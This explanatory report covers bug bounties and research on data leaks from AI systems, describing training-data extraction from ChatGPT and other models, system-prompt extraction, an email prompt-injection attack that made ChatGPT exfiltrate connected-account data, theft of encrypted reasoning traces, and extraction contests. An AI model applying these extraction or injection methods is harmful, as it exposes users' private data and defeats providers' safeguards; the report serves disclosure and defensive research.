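# Paying outside testers to find data leaks in AI systems

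## What leaks from AI systems, and how outsiders are paid to find it

Many companies that run AI systems pay outside researchers to find ways to make those systems disclose private data. On 26 December 2024, Sandeep Hodkasia, founder of the security-testing firm AppSecure, privately told Meta that any logged-in user of its Meta AI chatbot could read other people's prompts and the chatbot's answers. Meta's servers gave each prompt and its answer an easily guessed number, and did not check whether the person requesting an item was allowed to see it. Meta fixed the bug on 24 January 2025, found no evidence of abuse and paid Hodkasia $10,000, according to TechCrunch's *Meta fixes bug that could leak users’ AI prompts and generated content* (2025).

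A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for valid reports of security flaws. Google has run one since 2010, according to its *VRP 2025 Year in Review*. AI systems have given testers more kinds of flaws to find. In this field, data extraction means getting an AI system to reveal information that it holds or can reach but should not disclose. A leakage vector is a route by which the information can get out, and exfiltration is moving it to someone who has no right to it.

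### How a chatbot comes to hold data

A chatbot is built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to predict which words come next. Training adjusts the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that store what it has learned. The weights mostly capture general patterns, but they also store some passages so exactly that the model can reproduce them, which researchers call memorization.

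The model also works from its context, the text it receives with each request. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) lists what this usually includes: the developer's instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, the user's latest message, any documents the system has fetched, and the output of any tools. A user normally sees only some of this text, but the model receives all of it as a single stream. Labels mark which passages came from the developer and which from a stranger, but Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) point out in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets* that these labels are conventions. The model has to be trained to recognize which text outranks which, and this training does not always work.

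An agent is a model that can use tools and accounts. ChatGPT, for instance, can connect to a user's Gmail, Outlook, Google Drive or GitHub, so it can reach the data in those accounts. Ordinary software also surrounds the model, including databases of old conversations, login checks and servers that pass requests along, and Hodkasia's find was in this software.

### Four kinds of leak

Memorized training text is the kind of leak peculiar to language models. Recovering that text from what a model writes is called training data extraction. The usual test gives the model 50 tokens (word fragments) of a known training passage and checks whether it produces the next 50 exactly. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tried to extract whole books and measured how much came back in long, nearly word-for-word stretches. Gemini 2.5 Pro returned 76.8%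 of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* and Grok 3 returned 70.3%, both without any attempt to bypass their safeguards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned 95.8% after the researchers bypassed its refusals. GPT-4.1 stopped at the end of the first chapter. The team chose mainly books that an open model was already known to have memorized heavily, and most of its runs on eleven books still in copyright recovered a tenth of the text or less.

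The privacy worry is that a model can store a private person's details the same way it can store a public novel. Anyone who reports such a leak has to show that the text came from training, and a word-for-word match is not enough to prove that. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) found in one comparison that capable models repeated passages from outside their training data about as often as passages from inside it, because the passage was already in the prompt and the models copied it. The paper proposes counting a passage as extracted only if the model was more likely to produce it than comparable text it had not seen in training.

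AI systems can also leak hidden instructions and hidden reasoning. Serpa and colleagues placed a random 16-character code in the system prompt of 363 models, with an order never to reveal it, and had an AI agent under a researcher's direction try to extract it. They got the code from 296 models. Of the rest, they discarded 17 and left 50 pending, so the study did not show that any model was safe. It counted a single success per model, so it did not measure the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that work. The code was also a meaningless string rather than sensitive data such as a customer's password. Still, the results show that instructing a model to keep a secret is poor protection for it.

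*Just Ask* (2026) tried to extract real system prompts and reported success on all 41 commercial models tested, counting an extraction as successful if the recovered text reached a set score for consistency. This is weaker evidence than a match with a known secret. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026), found that GPT and Claude models had no system prompt when he reached them through the interface programmers use. He still got replies claiming that one existed, and plausible invented versions when he pressed.

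Hidden reasoning is the long working that newer models write before they reply. Providers conceal it, partly so that competitors cannot train on it, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent an encrypted copy to the customer's computer, which returned it with the next request. Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that the providers had not tied these encrypted blocks to the account or conversation that produced them. The researchers used that weakness to recover reasoning from all three companies' models. They then gathered 6,708 agent sessions that people had posted online and decoded 315,320 blocks. The secrets in real users' sessions included 62 API keys (the passwords that programs use) and 33 ordinary passwords. Some of these secrets appeared nowhere in the visible conversation. Even people who carefully removed secrets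 from a session before posting it could not read or edit the encrypted part. The researchers did not have the original reasoning to compare with, but the length of the decoded text closely matched the provider's token count.

A user's own data can leak through prompt injection, in which an attacker plants text in a web page, email or file that an AI system then follows as an instruction. Jailbreaking is a different attack that gets past a model's restrictions on what it will write, and success at one does not establish success at the other. Zvika Babo of the security company Radware showed that a single email could cause ChatGPT to collect data from a user's connected accounts and send it out through links. The user only had to ask ChatGPT for help with their mail, without clicking on anything. Babo reported this in September 2025 through Bugcrowd, a platform that runs bounties for other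 companies, and OpenAI fixed it in mid-December, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Attack Lets ChatGPT User Steal Data*.

Finally, an access-control fault gives data to the wrong person because a check in the software is missing or broken, as at Meta AI. Exploiting one takes no trickery with language. Such a fault tends to behave the same way every time, so it is easy to demonstrate and comparatively easy to repair, and Meta fixed its fault in 29 days. OpenAI (2026) sends reports of these faults to its security bounty, while a newer safety bounty takes planted-text attacks and leaks of reasoning.

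### Four ways of paying outsiders

In a commissioned test, the company contracts named testers, agrees the scope, access and length of the work with them, and pays a fee whatever they find. The company therefore bears the risk that they find nothing, though it still gets a record of what competent people tried and how far they got. Because the fee doesn't depend on results, testers can spend a week on an unpromising idea.

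Under a bounty, a tester who works for a month and finds nothing earns nothing. In a private bounty, the company invites the testers. The bounty platform HackerOne suggests in *AI Bug Bounty* that clients invite testers from a leaderboard of people with a record of finding flaws in AI models. OpenAI takes applications for private campaigns on particular harms, such as dangerous biological content. Invited testers still risk finding nothing and going unpaid, but they compete with fewer people, which matters because companies normally pay only the first person to report a given flaw.

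Anyone can submit to a public bounty, and most submissions earn nothing. Meta (2025) counted around 13,000 submissions that year across all its products and paid more than $4 million for almost 800 valid ones, or about 6%. Outsiders produced the other 12,000 or so without pay, and Meta still had to read them. Google's *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gives a better ratio for AI alone, with about one in six of more than 140 reports leading a product team to change something. A lack of reports is hard to interpret, because it may mean that the system is sound or that nobody thought the reward worth the effort.

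A timed contest runs between fixed dates. Google's invitation-only AI event in Tokyo in April 2025 drew more than 70 reports and paid out over $400,000. From 17 February to 18 March 2026, Microsoft ran a bounty on Microsoft 365 Copilot, its AI assistant for office software, open only to participants in its live hacking event. Both contests were private, but others admit anyone. Contestants risk finding nothing before the contest ends, while the organizer pays for the event and any prize money it has guaranteed.

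### From scope to retest

Suppose a shop wants outsiders to test an assistant that can look up customers' orders. The shop first defines the scope, which states which systems testers may attack and which results count. HackerOne recommends writing the scope in plain sentences, for example that the assistant should not access other users' data, and listing exclusions just as plainly, such as harmless made-up answers.

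Testers also need access to the system. HackerOne advises giving them a copy filled with dummy data, accounts made in advance, and a freeze on non-urgent updates during testing. Meta tells its testers to use test accounts and never to interact with another person's account without written consent. A programme may add a safe harbour, a promise not to take legal or account action against testers who follow the rules. Without arrangements like these, testers run into defences meant for criminals. OpenAI's coding agent halted during Green's experiments until he supplied photographs of his driving licence. Later, it and Anthropic's coding agent both declined to help him extract confidential instructions, so he finished the work with another company's model.

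Suppose a tester finds that a note planted in an order makes an AI assistant disclose a stranger's address. Because a model's output varies from one run to the next, she has to repeat the attack before she reports it; OpenAI's safety bounty requires such attacks to work at least half the time. Her report should identify the model, its version, the product she used to reach it and her location. Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *FLARE-AI*, compared 12 reporting systems and found that most collected only the model's name or left the remaining details to free text. The longest form had 53 fields, while OpenAI's form on Bugcrowd had seven. Longer forms make reports faster to check but discourage people from reporting.

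This checking, called triage, establishes whether a report is valid, how severe the flaw is, and whether someone else has already sent it. Validity is unusually hard to judge here because a language model can invent convincing details about a person who doesn't exist. Adam Uzonyi (2026) recounts in *URGENT* telling OpenAI that ChatGPT, in ordinary use, had shown him what looked like another person's medical data. A reviewer closed the report as not reproducible, but OpenAI later reopened it after an internal review found a real fault that "occurred only in narrow conditions". It fixed the fault and paid him $2,000. Uzonyi writes in his summary that OpenAI confirmed the data was authentic, but in his chronology he writes that OpenAI did not confirm this. Outsiders cannot settle the question because only the company's records show whether the person exists. Testers can avoid this problem by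 planting a canary, a unique fake secret whose reappearance proves a leak. Researchers led by the security firm Dragos put canaries into nearly two million prompts in 2026 to trace where AI providers let data travel, as reported in Cybernews' *AI routers are leaking your passwords. Here's the proof*.

Companies triaging reports can also misjudge what a weakness could lead to. Green reported the portable reasoning blocks to OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026, three months before Panfilov and colleagues published their attack. OpenAI said it could not reproduce his result, and Anthropic saw no security implications. Green had mostly failed, though, to extract anything from the blocks that a model had been told to withhold, and he said so.

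Payment usually depends on severity. On HackerOne's sample scale, a leaked system prompt rated high severity earns ten times as much as one whose contents are not sensitive. The company has to fix the vulnerability, the weakness that makes a whole family of attacks possible, as well as block the exploit, the single working attack in the report. After an earlier attack, OpenAI restricted how ChatGPT could alter links, but Babo's email attack succeeded by sending data out in a way that complied with the restriction. Companies also choose whether to disclose the problem publicly. The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* describes three companies that paid for reports of stolen keys and published no advisory, which left people on older versions unaware of the danger.

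A paid attack can also help the owner improve the logs, detectors and planted markers it uses to spot leaks. Meta's detectors now recognize one rewarded attack on its Muse agent and 100 variations of it, according to eWEEK's *Meta Muse $300,000 Bug Bounty Security Flaw Explained*, though Meta gave no false-alarm rate. The last step is to retest the attack. Panfilov and colleagues could no longer carry out their attacks after they told the providers. Ahmed and colleagues waited 90 days after giving notice and found that their procedure still worked on some of the systems. The results probably differ because of where the data is stored. A provider can change which encrypted blocks its servers accept without changing the model, but a memorized book stays in the model's weights.

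Companies differ most over three choices in this cycle: pay, access and time. They decide whether to pay for effort or results, and how much to pay for each kind of leak. Access ranges from the product that any customer sees to test accounts, documentation and planted secrets. Companies also decide how long testers have to search, and how long the company has to repair a flaw before testers publish it. These choices can partly substitute for one another. A company that supplies good documentation and ready-made accounts reduces the unpaid hours a tester has to risk, so it may be able to attract the same work with less money.

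## Training text recovered from ChatGPT in 2023

On 11 July 2023 Milad Nasr, a researcher at Google DeepMind, was working on attacks for an unrelated paper when he noticed that ChatGPT would do a certain kind of repetitive task for a while, then drift into unrelated text. On 31 July he and his colleagues found long stretches of that text, word for word, in The Pile, a public dataset for training language models. ChatGPT was writing out parts of its training data. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) reported the finding that November. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025) later gave exact figures and added a second attack. The team had no inside access to ChatGPT and used the paid interface that OpenAI offers to any programmer.

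### Why ChatGPT had looked safe

Developers build a chatbot in stages. The first, pre-training, teaches the model to predict text. This produces a base model, which continues any text it receives. In a later stage called alignment, developers train the model to hold a conversation, follow policies and refuse some requests.

Researchers could already find memorized text in base models by feeding them short random snippets from the web, letting them continue, and checking the output against known text. This method fails on a chatbot because the chat software wraps each message in a format that marks whose turn it is, so the model replies to the snippet instead of continuing it. Alignment may also have taught the model to decline to recite memorized text.

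The team ran this standard test on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI had tuned for chat, and collected 50 million tokens of output. Passages copied from the web made up 0.02% of those tokens. For GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for conversation, the share was at least 0.85%, about 40 times as high. Anyone who tested only the chat model would have concluded that it had memorized almost nothing.

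The team then used the text extracted by the new method to check the usual 50-token completion test. ChatGPT completed only 3.5% of the 1,000 longest passages it had already recited, so the test missed nearly all of this text, which the team knew was in the model.

It is less certain why a repetitive task should undo alignment. The team's best guess is that the cause lies in how developers join training documents end to end, with a special marker between them. The model learns to ignore whatever came before the marker. Long repetition seems to act like that marker, so the model drops the conversation and starts afresh, as a base model would. In LLaMA 7B, an open model from Meta, the researchers saw the model's internal representation of a repeated token grow closer to that of the marker. But LLaMA 7B did not recite training data when it drifted, so this evidence helps explain why a model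 leaves the conversation but does little to explain why it then recites.

In a later test, all 12 open models drifted in the same way but almost never recited training text. Even LLaMA 65B did so in fewer than 0.14% of cases. The team suspected that OpenAI had run the same data through training many times, which lets a smaller and cheaper model perform well but also increases memorization. OpenAI had not published how it trained the model, so outsiders could not check this.

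### Matching the output against the web

OpenAI kept its training data secret, so the researchers could not check ChatGPT's output against it directly. As a stand-in, they merged four large public datasets into 9 terabytes of text, most of it from the web. They then built a suffix array, an index that sorts every position in the text alphabetically by what follows it. A computer can find any passage in the index by repeatedly halving the section left to search. The index filled 45 terabytes, and the whole evaluation took three weeks on one very large rented machine.

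A passage counted as extracted only if at least 50 consecutive tokens, about 38 words, matched exactly. To set that threshold, the researchers looked for accidental overlap between the datasets and news articles written after the datasets were collected. Apart from direct quotations, they found none longer than 25 tokens, and they doubled that figure to be safe. They also excluded trivial strings such as lists of numbers. The model could not have copied the passages from the prompt, because the prompt contained only the repetitive task.

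The automatic check undercounts because its stand-in for the training data could not contain everything OpenAI had used. The team searched Google by hand for 494 outputs and found 150 on the web, while the automatic check had found only 70.

With $200 of queries, the team recovered 27,171 distinct passages, at less than a cent each. The longest ran to more than 4,000 characters and came from a website's terms of service. Others included poems, program code, a bitcoin address and the contact details of dozens of people. In 2023 the researchers searched 15,000 outputs for many kinds of personal information, checked what they found against the datasets, and reported that 16.9% contained some. For the 2025 paper they used automatic pattern matching to search 15,309 outputs for only phone numbers and email addresses, and found them in 9.5%. The second figure is lower mostly because the search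 was narrower, and Nasr and colleagues warn that automatic matching makes mistakes.

The researchers confirmed passages by finding them in public data, so every confirmed passage was already public somewhere. Text that OpenAI had licensed or obtained privately would have failed this check even if ChatGPT had reproduced it perfectly. The experiment showed that the model would output memorized text on a large scale, but not whether any of that text was secret.

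### Estimating the total

The researchers wanted to know how much training text a richer attacker could get. They began with a method ecologists use to count fish. The ecologists catch and mark N fish, return them to the lake, then catch K more and count the L that are marked. The lake holds roughly NK/L fish. If they mark 100 fish and 10 of the next 100 they catch are marked, the estimate is 1,000.

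The formula assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch, but a model recites some memorized passages far more often than others. The common ones keep turning up, which makes L too high and the estimate too low. The team therefore used the Good–Turing estimator, which does not make this assumption. In its simplest form, the chance that the next catch is new equals the number of items seen exactly once divided by the total number of catches. ChatGPT had produced over 93% of the passages only once, so most further finds would also have been new. The researchers could project the total far beyond what they had paid for by repeatedly simulating the next catch and updating the counts.

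The projection needs a great deal of data to stabilize. It took about 500 million extracted examples for GPT-Neo 6B, an open model that the team could sample almost without limit, and ChatGPT had yielded a tiny fraction of that. The researchers advised against relying on their Good–Turing figure and instead compared ChatGPT's early results with the curve for GPT-Neo 6B. If ChatGPT's curve kept the same shape, the team could extract hundreds of millions of 50-token passages, or about a gigabyte.

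The gigabyte estimate became one of the best-known numbers from the work, but the evidence for it is much weaker than for the count of 27,171. It assumes that two quite different models behave alike at a scale that nobody tested on ChatGPT. The team actually had several megabytes. The researchers expected the true total to be higher than a gigabyte, and their undercounting gives some reason to agree, but the data are not enough to estimate how much higher.

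### Blocking the attack and removing the weakness

The team sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days, a customary period in security research, before publishing on 28 November. Other people had already noticed the strange behaviour in early August and discussed it publicly, without realizing that the output was training data. When 404 Media tried the attack for its article *Google Researchers Attack Convinces ChatGPT to Reveal Its Training Data*, ChatGPT refused the request.

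*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, a post that accompanied the paper, argues that blocking the exploit, which gave the model a repetitive task, does not fully fix the problem. OpenAI could block it by filtering out prompts or outputs with heavy repetition, or by training the model to refuse such prompts. But the underlying vulnerability was the model's tendency to drift out of its chat behaviour, together with the training text stored in its weights. A different exploit might reach the same text without any repetition.

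Removing stored text is much harder than filtering a prompt. One approach is to remove repeated material from the training data, because models memorize best what they see often. The team tested this deduplication on Pythia, a family of open models trained with and without it. From the 6.9-billion-parameter model, they extracted 1.28 million distinct passages without deduplication and 1.31 million with it. The projected totals were almost identical. The researchers attributed this to coarse deduplication. A finer version might do better, but their results offer no evidence that it would.

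A developer could also train on the data for fewer passes and accept a weaker model for the same running cost. Both remedies require pre-training a new model. Further tuning had not erased the text from existing models. ChatGPT and its Instruct relative had memorized the same passages, although they had probably been tuned differently. A company that receives a report like this one can therefore block the known extraction method within days, but it can remove the memorized text only by training a new model.

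The researchers had warned that OpenAI's filter might not last. It looked for repeats of a single token, and in January 2024 Dropbox's security team, which was testing OpenAI's models for the company's own use, found that repeats of longer strings got past it. According to Dropbox's *Bye Bye Bye*, these variants extracted training data from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, although Nasr's team had not got the original attack to work on GPT-4. Dropbox reported the gap on 24 January. OpenAI confirmed both findings and by 29 January had widened the filter and added a time limit on long-running requests, according to ZenML, a software company that summarized the case.

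### What a tester could have earned

OpenAI had opened its public bounty on 11 April 2023, three months before Nasr's discovery (OpenAI, 2023). The bounty would not have clearly covered the discovery. TechTarget reported at the time that the rules put the content of prompts and responses "strictly out of scope" unless it had a further, directly verifiable effect on the security of a covered service. OpenAI's reason was that model safety problems are not separate bugs that someone can fix directly.

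The ChatGPT case partly supports that reasoning. Nobody could patch the memorized text, but the gap Dropbox found in the filter was as discrete as an ordinary software bug, and OpenAI closed it in five days. A rule that excludes everything a model writes also excludes fixable faults in the software that guards the model.

The exclusion was still in force in a November 2025 version of the rules, which offered $200 to $6,500 for most flaws and at most $20,000. In that version, OpenAI invited researchers to submit papers by email and said it might reward academic work on training data and similar topics "in some very limited cases", but it set no amount. The researchers' account of their disclosure mentions no payment, though they later thanked OpenAI for free credits and for access to a service for further training GPT-4. Google's bounty, by contrast, came to cover training-data leaks.

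The rules in that version also require a tester who comes across other people's data to stop, report it at once and delete every copy. Read strictly, this would end an extraction study as soon as it turned up a stranger's phone number. Nasr's team could show that the problem was widespread only because it kept going, stored the output and compared thousands of passages. A bounty hunter who obeyed the rule would have had a single odd output to report, which a reviewer could easily have dismissed as something the model made up.

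The queries cost very little, but the work also took considerable expertise and three weeks of computing. The 2025 paper lists authors from Google DeepMind, ETH Zurich, the University of Washington and Cornell. Such researchers draw salaries and benefit from publishing, so they could investigate an anomaly without a promised reward. An independent tester would have risked weeks of work for a payment that OpenAI could choose not to make.

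The researchers argued that companies should test the base model, the aligned model and the finished product, because alignment had hidden the problem so well. Outsiders could reach only the last two, so a company would have to give testers access to the base model or test it itself.

### Extraction after the filter

By early 2024, Nasr's team had a second attack that did not rely on repetition. It used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, which trains a model further on a customer's own examples. With 1,000 examples and $3, the researchers taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to continue text instead of chatting. Nearly 24% of the resulting model's outputs then contained a memorized passage that was not among those examples. For GPT-4, the attack cost $30 and the rate was about 20%. The attack could also target particular passages. Given the openings of passages that ChatGPT had recited earlier, the fine-tuned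 model completed more than 75% of them exactly for 50 tokens. For excerpts from published books the figure was 4%, though nobody outside OpenAI knew how many of those books the model had trained on.

The 2025 paper describes the repetition attack as patched and the fine-tuning attack as harder to patch without significant changes to the service. The team also spent $113 running repetitive tasks on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and recovered text from 23 training documents. Gemini leaked far less than ChatGPT had.

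By 2025, researchers had gone from recovering paragraphs to recovering whole books. The longest near-verbatim passage that Ahmed and colleagues extracted from Gemini 2.5 Pro was 9,070 words. They counted only matches of at least 100 words, a stricter standard than the 2023 team's. As a control, they tried to extract a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models had finished training, and failed with every model. Extracting the first *Harry Potter* book cost about $120 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, $8.16 with Grok 3 and $2.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4.1 refused early, but a more persistent version of the procedure extracted more text, so the model's refusals had also concealed memorized text.

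Ahmed and colleagues notified all four companies on 9 September 2025, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI acknowledged the report. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's chat product, though the researchers did not claim that their report had caused this. Retiring a model prevents people from extracting the text it memorized, unless its successor has memorized the same books.

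The largest claim came in March 2026, in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into prose, a task a writing assistant might well perform. They then gave the models summaries of copyrighted books left out of the fine-tuning. They reported recovering up to 85–90% of some books, including single passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors.

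Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, rejects the 85–90% figure but accepts the long runs as genuine. Cooper co-authored the ChatGPT papers and the book study by Ahmed and colleagues, and wrote the critique after people planning copyright lawsuits asked about the result. The figure counts any match of five words, and ordinary phrases can match by chance at that length. The models also had 100 tries at each excerpt, and the summaries in the prompts could include the book's wording. Liu's own breakdown of the tests across different authors shows that about 77% of the matched words were in runs of five to nine words and under 6% were in runs of 50 or more.

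Liu and colleagues partly answer this. Given the same summaries before fine-tuning, GPT-4o scored only about 7%, with no run longer than 26 words, so the summaries alone cannot account for the jump. Still, fine-tuning may make a model better at guessing a book's wording from its plot, and the comparison cannot separate good guessing from recall. Using summaries of a book too new for any model to have seen would test that directly. Until someone does that test, the long runs are the safer evidence, and they are enough to show that the models held long passages they did not ordinarily output. For *Coraline*, runs of 50 words or more from GPT-4o covered 69% of the book.

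In the two book studies, Google's filter for recited text blocked passages from a number of Liu's books and returned empty responses in some of Ahmed's runs until the researchers changed their settings. Such a filter needs a reference copy of whatever it is meant to stop. Google can keep a copy of a bestselling novel, but listing every private phone number and address that a model may have picked up from the web is much harder. None of this research covers the models on sale in late 2026, which may leak more or less.

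## Contests and checks with known secrets

In 2023, researchers got ChatGPT to recite training text, but they could confirm a passage only by finding the same words in public data, and they had to estimate how much they had missed. Knowing the right answers in advance avoids both problems. Organizers can get these answers by drawing questions from a public training set, or by planting a secret in the training data and checking whether the model reveals it.

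### The Training Data Extraction Challenge

In August 2022, eight researchers, most of them at Google, announced a contest for the 2023 meeting of SaTML, an academic conference on secure machine learning. They included Carlini and Nasr, who later led the ChatGPT work. Entrants attacked GPT-Neo 1.3B, a small open model trained on The Pile. Anyone could download both, so the organizers could look up the answer to every question they set.

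Ecosyste.ms' *Awesome* reproduces the rules. Each question was the usual 50-token completion test on a passage from The Pile. Entrants received the first half, the prefix, and had to recover the second half, the suffix, exactly. They had 15,000 passages with answers to practise on and another 1,000 for a trial round. The final round, in January 2023, used 1,000 passages whose answers the organizers withheld until the contest closed.

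The organizers chose only passages that GPT-Neo had memorized, meaning that the model produced the suffix exactly when given enough of the preceding text. They also made sure that each prefix had only one continuation in The Pile. A perfect score was therefore possible in principle, and a miss meant that the attack had failed, whereas a miss with ChatGPT could also mean that the model had never stored the text. However, an attack that recovers 40% of the passages does not show that GPT-Neo leaks 40% of its training data, because the organizers left out everything the model could not reproduce.

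Entrants listed their guesses in order of confidence. The scoring program read down the list, counted the correct suffixes and stopped at the 100th wrong one. If two entrants each make 1,000 guesses and get 400 right, one who puts all the correct guesses first scores 400, while one who mixes right and wrong guesses evenly scores only about 67. The rule rewards an attacker for knowing which outputs are genuine, which an outsider who reports a leak to a company also has to know.

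Entries also had to run within 24 hours on one specified computer. Most existing attacks stopped improving after about ten hours of computing, so the organizers hoped this limit would reduce the advantage of faster code. At 100 errors, those attacks recovered about 35% of the suffixes.

The contest paid nothing. The organizers pointed out that cheating would be easy, since an entrant could search The Pile for a prefix and copy the text that followed. They required entrants to submit their code before the final prefixes came out, so that they could rerun it, and they banned using other models trained on The Pile. These precautions may be enough when only reputation is at stake. A contest with large prizes would need answers that entrants could not look up.

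### Finding the text and recognizing it

In *Targeted Attack on GPT-Neo for the SATML Language Model Data Extraction Challenge*, Al-Kaswan, Izadi and van Deursen (2023) of Delft University of Technology used GPT-Neo to generate 100 candidate suffixes for each prefix. On 1,000 practice passages, the correct suffix was among the candidates 66.9% of the time. The team then kept only the candidate with the highest probability under the model, which was correct 49.8% of the time.

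In the second stage, the team used a small classifier, trained on the other 14,000 practice passages, to estimate which of the remaining guesses were genuine. With the guesses ranked by these estimates, the team's attack got 405 suffixes right before the 100th error, against 301 for the organizers' sample attack. The team's attack scored 413 on the passages from the trial round. The whole process took about an hour on one consumer graphics card. In a later paper, the team described its entry as the winner.

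The model wrote out the correct text for about two-thirds of the passages, but the team could identify it with few mistakes for only two-fifths. The team could measure this gap only because there was an answer key.

*Bag of Tricks for Training Data Extraction from Language Models* (Yu, Pang and colleagues, 2023) used the contest's passages as a benchmark to test about a dozen changes to the basic attack. One of the most useful was to have GPT-Neo predict each token several times, with slightly different amounts of preceding text, and average the predictions. This raised the share of correct suffixes from 19.5% to about 47%. Adding a ranking rule that favoured suffixes containing tokens the model gave very high probability made almost no difference, with the two together reaching 46.8%.

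The size of the gain also depends on the starting point. In other experiments in the same paper, the basic attack scored 37.0%, and a standard search method that tracks two promising continuations at once raised that to 50.6%. When its score is converted to the contest's count, the combination of averaging and ranking got about 344 suffixes right before the 100th error. The Delft team got 405, though the two teams may not have tested the same 1,000 passages.

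The two teams also disagree about how often the passages occurred in The Pile, which matters because models memorize repeated text best. Yu and colleagues wrote that each appeared only once, while the Delft team wrote that the organizers had kept only sequences that occurred at least five times. The published rules required each prefix to have a single continuation, but a passage repeated word for word in many documents would also meet that condition. The contest is therefore weak evidence that a model will recite something it saw only once.

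*CoSPED* (2025) later reported an extraction rate of up to 64.6% on GPT-Neo 1.3B. It used soft prompts, sets of numbers that an attacker tunes and feeds to the model in place of words. Tuning them normally requires access to the model's weights, so the technique suits a developer testing its own model better than an outsider testing a commercial chatbot.

An answer key is harder to make when a developer does not publish its training data. The Delft team faced this problem in *Traces of Memorisation in Large Language Models for Code* (2023), which tested models that write code. They took Python files with at least five copies on the code-sharing site GitHub, assuming the models had probably seen them. They kept 1,000 passages that one model could complete from 100 tokens of context, then gave a range of models only the last 50 of those tokens. The largest model, CodeGen-Mono-16B, completed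 47% of the passages. The passages included usernames, email addresses and API keys, although search engines could already find them. A failure was harder to interpret than in the contest, because some of the models might never have seen the passage.

### Contests that paid

Microsoft ran a paid contest for the same 2023 conference. Entrants had to decide whether a given record had been in a model's training data, which is easier than recovering the record itself. Each of the four tracks offered $2,000 to the winner and $1,000 to the runner-up. The most popular track, on models that classify images, drew 300 entries, while the least popular drew 17 and had no runner-up. One entrant won all four tracks. Since the prizes were identical, the difference in entries must have had another cause, perhaps how familiar the task was.

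The following year's SaTML contest was closer to a leak test on a working chatbot. Teams first built defences to stop a model from revealing a secret in its instructions, and other teams then tried to extract the secret by chatting with the model. SPY Lab, a research group at ETH Zurich, organized the contest and offered $2,000, $1,000 and $500 to the top three teams on each side, or $7,000 in all. The organizers accepted 44 of 72 defences after checking that the chatbots were still useful. The attackers held 137,063 chats, and 35 teams broke at least one defence. The organizers knew every secret, so they could verify a claimed success by comparing two strings, and a convincing secret made up by the model could not pass as a leak.

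NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, hosted an LLM Privacy Challenge in 2024. AntTech's *Ant Group’s Morse & ARCLab Wins Both Attack and Defense Tracks* reports that a joint team from the Chinese company Ant Group and Zhejiang University won the track for extracting training data and the award for best practical defence. Its defences included data cleaning and differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise to limit any single record's influence on the model. This is the winner's own announcement, and winning shows only that the team beat the other entrants, not how much private data its attack recovered.

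### Exposure: measuring a planted secret

A developer can also create the answer before training. It writes a canary into the training data, trains the model and then measures how strongly the model prefers that secret to others of the same form. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2019) proposed a measure of this preference, called exposure, in *The Secret Sharer*:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the planted secret)

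To find the rank, the developer has the model assign a probability to each possible secret in the same sentence, then sorts the secrets from most to least probable. For example, the canary might be a door code of four characters, each drawn at random from a set of 32, which gives 32 × 32 × 32 × 32 = 1,048,576 possible codes, or 2 to the power of 20. If the planted code ranks 1st, its exposure is 20 − 0 = 20 bits, the maximum. If it ranks 1,024th, its exposure is 20 − 10 = 10 bits. If it ranks last, its exposure is zero.

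A model that had learned nothing about the planted code would rank it at random. The chance of reaching an exposure of at least k bits by luck is 1 in 2 to the power of k, or about one in a thousand for 10 bits and one in a million for 20. Exposure also indicates how much the model would help someone guess the code. At 10 bits, an attacker who tried codes in the model's order would reach the right one on the 1,024th attempt, compared with about half a million attempts on average for blind guessing.

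A developer can plant some codes once, others ten times and others a hundred times to see how much repetition it takes before the model retains them. Carlini, Liu and colleagues used exposure to test Smart Compose, a Google feature that learned from users' messages and suggests how to finish a sentence in an email. Longer secrets, such as the 16-character codes that Serpa and colleagues hid in system prompts, have too many possible values to rank one by one, so the developer has to estimate the rank from a sample.

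Measuring exposure requires permission to add text to the training data and access to the model's probabilities. Bounty hunters normally have neither, so the test is for the developer or a commissioned tester with inside access. High exposure also does not prove that the model would disclose the secret in ordinary conversation, because the developer supplied the exact sentence around it.

### Fake secrets in nearly two million prompts

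Outsiders can plant canaries too, as long as they use their own prompts. A prompt often passes through several companies on its way to a model. A router gives customers a single connection to many models and forwards each request to a company that hosts the chosen model, sometimes through a reseller. Any company along the route may be able to read the prompt.

HD Moore, chief research officer at the security firm Dragos, tested these routes between July and November 2026 with nearly two million prompts. Each prompt carried a single-use web address, a fake login, and a real key to an empty Amazon Web Services (AWS) cloud account, according to Under30CEO's *AI Data Privacy Gap*. UA.News' *Study finds secret leaks in AI service chains* reports that Moore sent each secret in only one request to one provider. Anyone who used a secret must have got it, directly or indirectly, from that request.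 The team watched for use of the planted items and ignored the models' replies, so it did not need to judge whether those replies were genuine.

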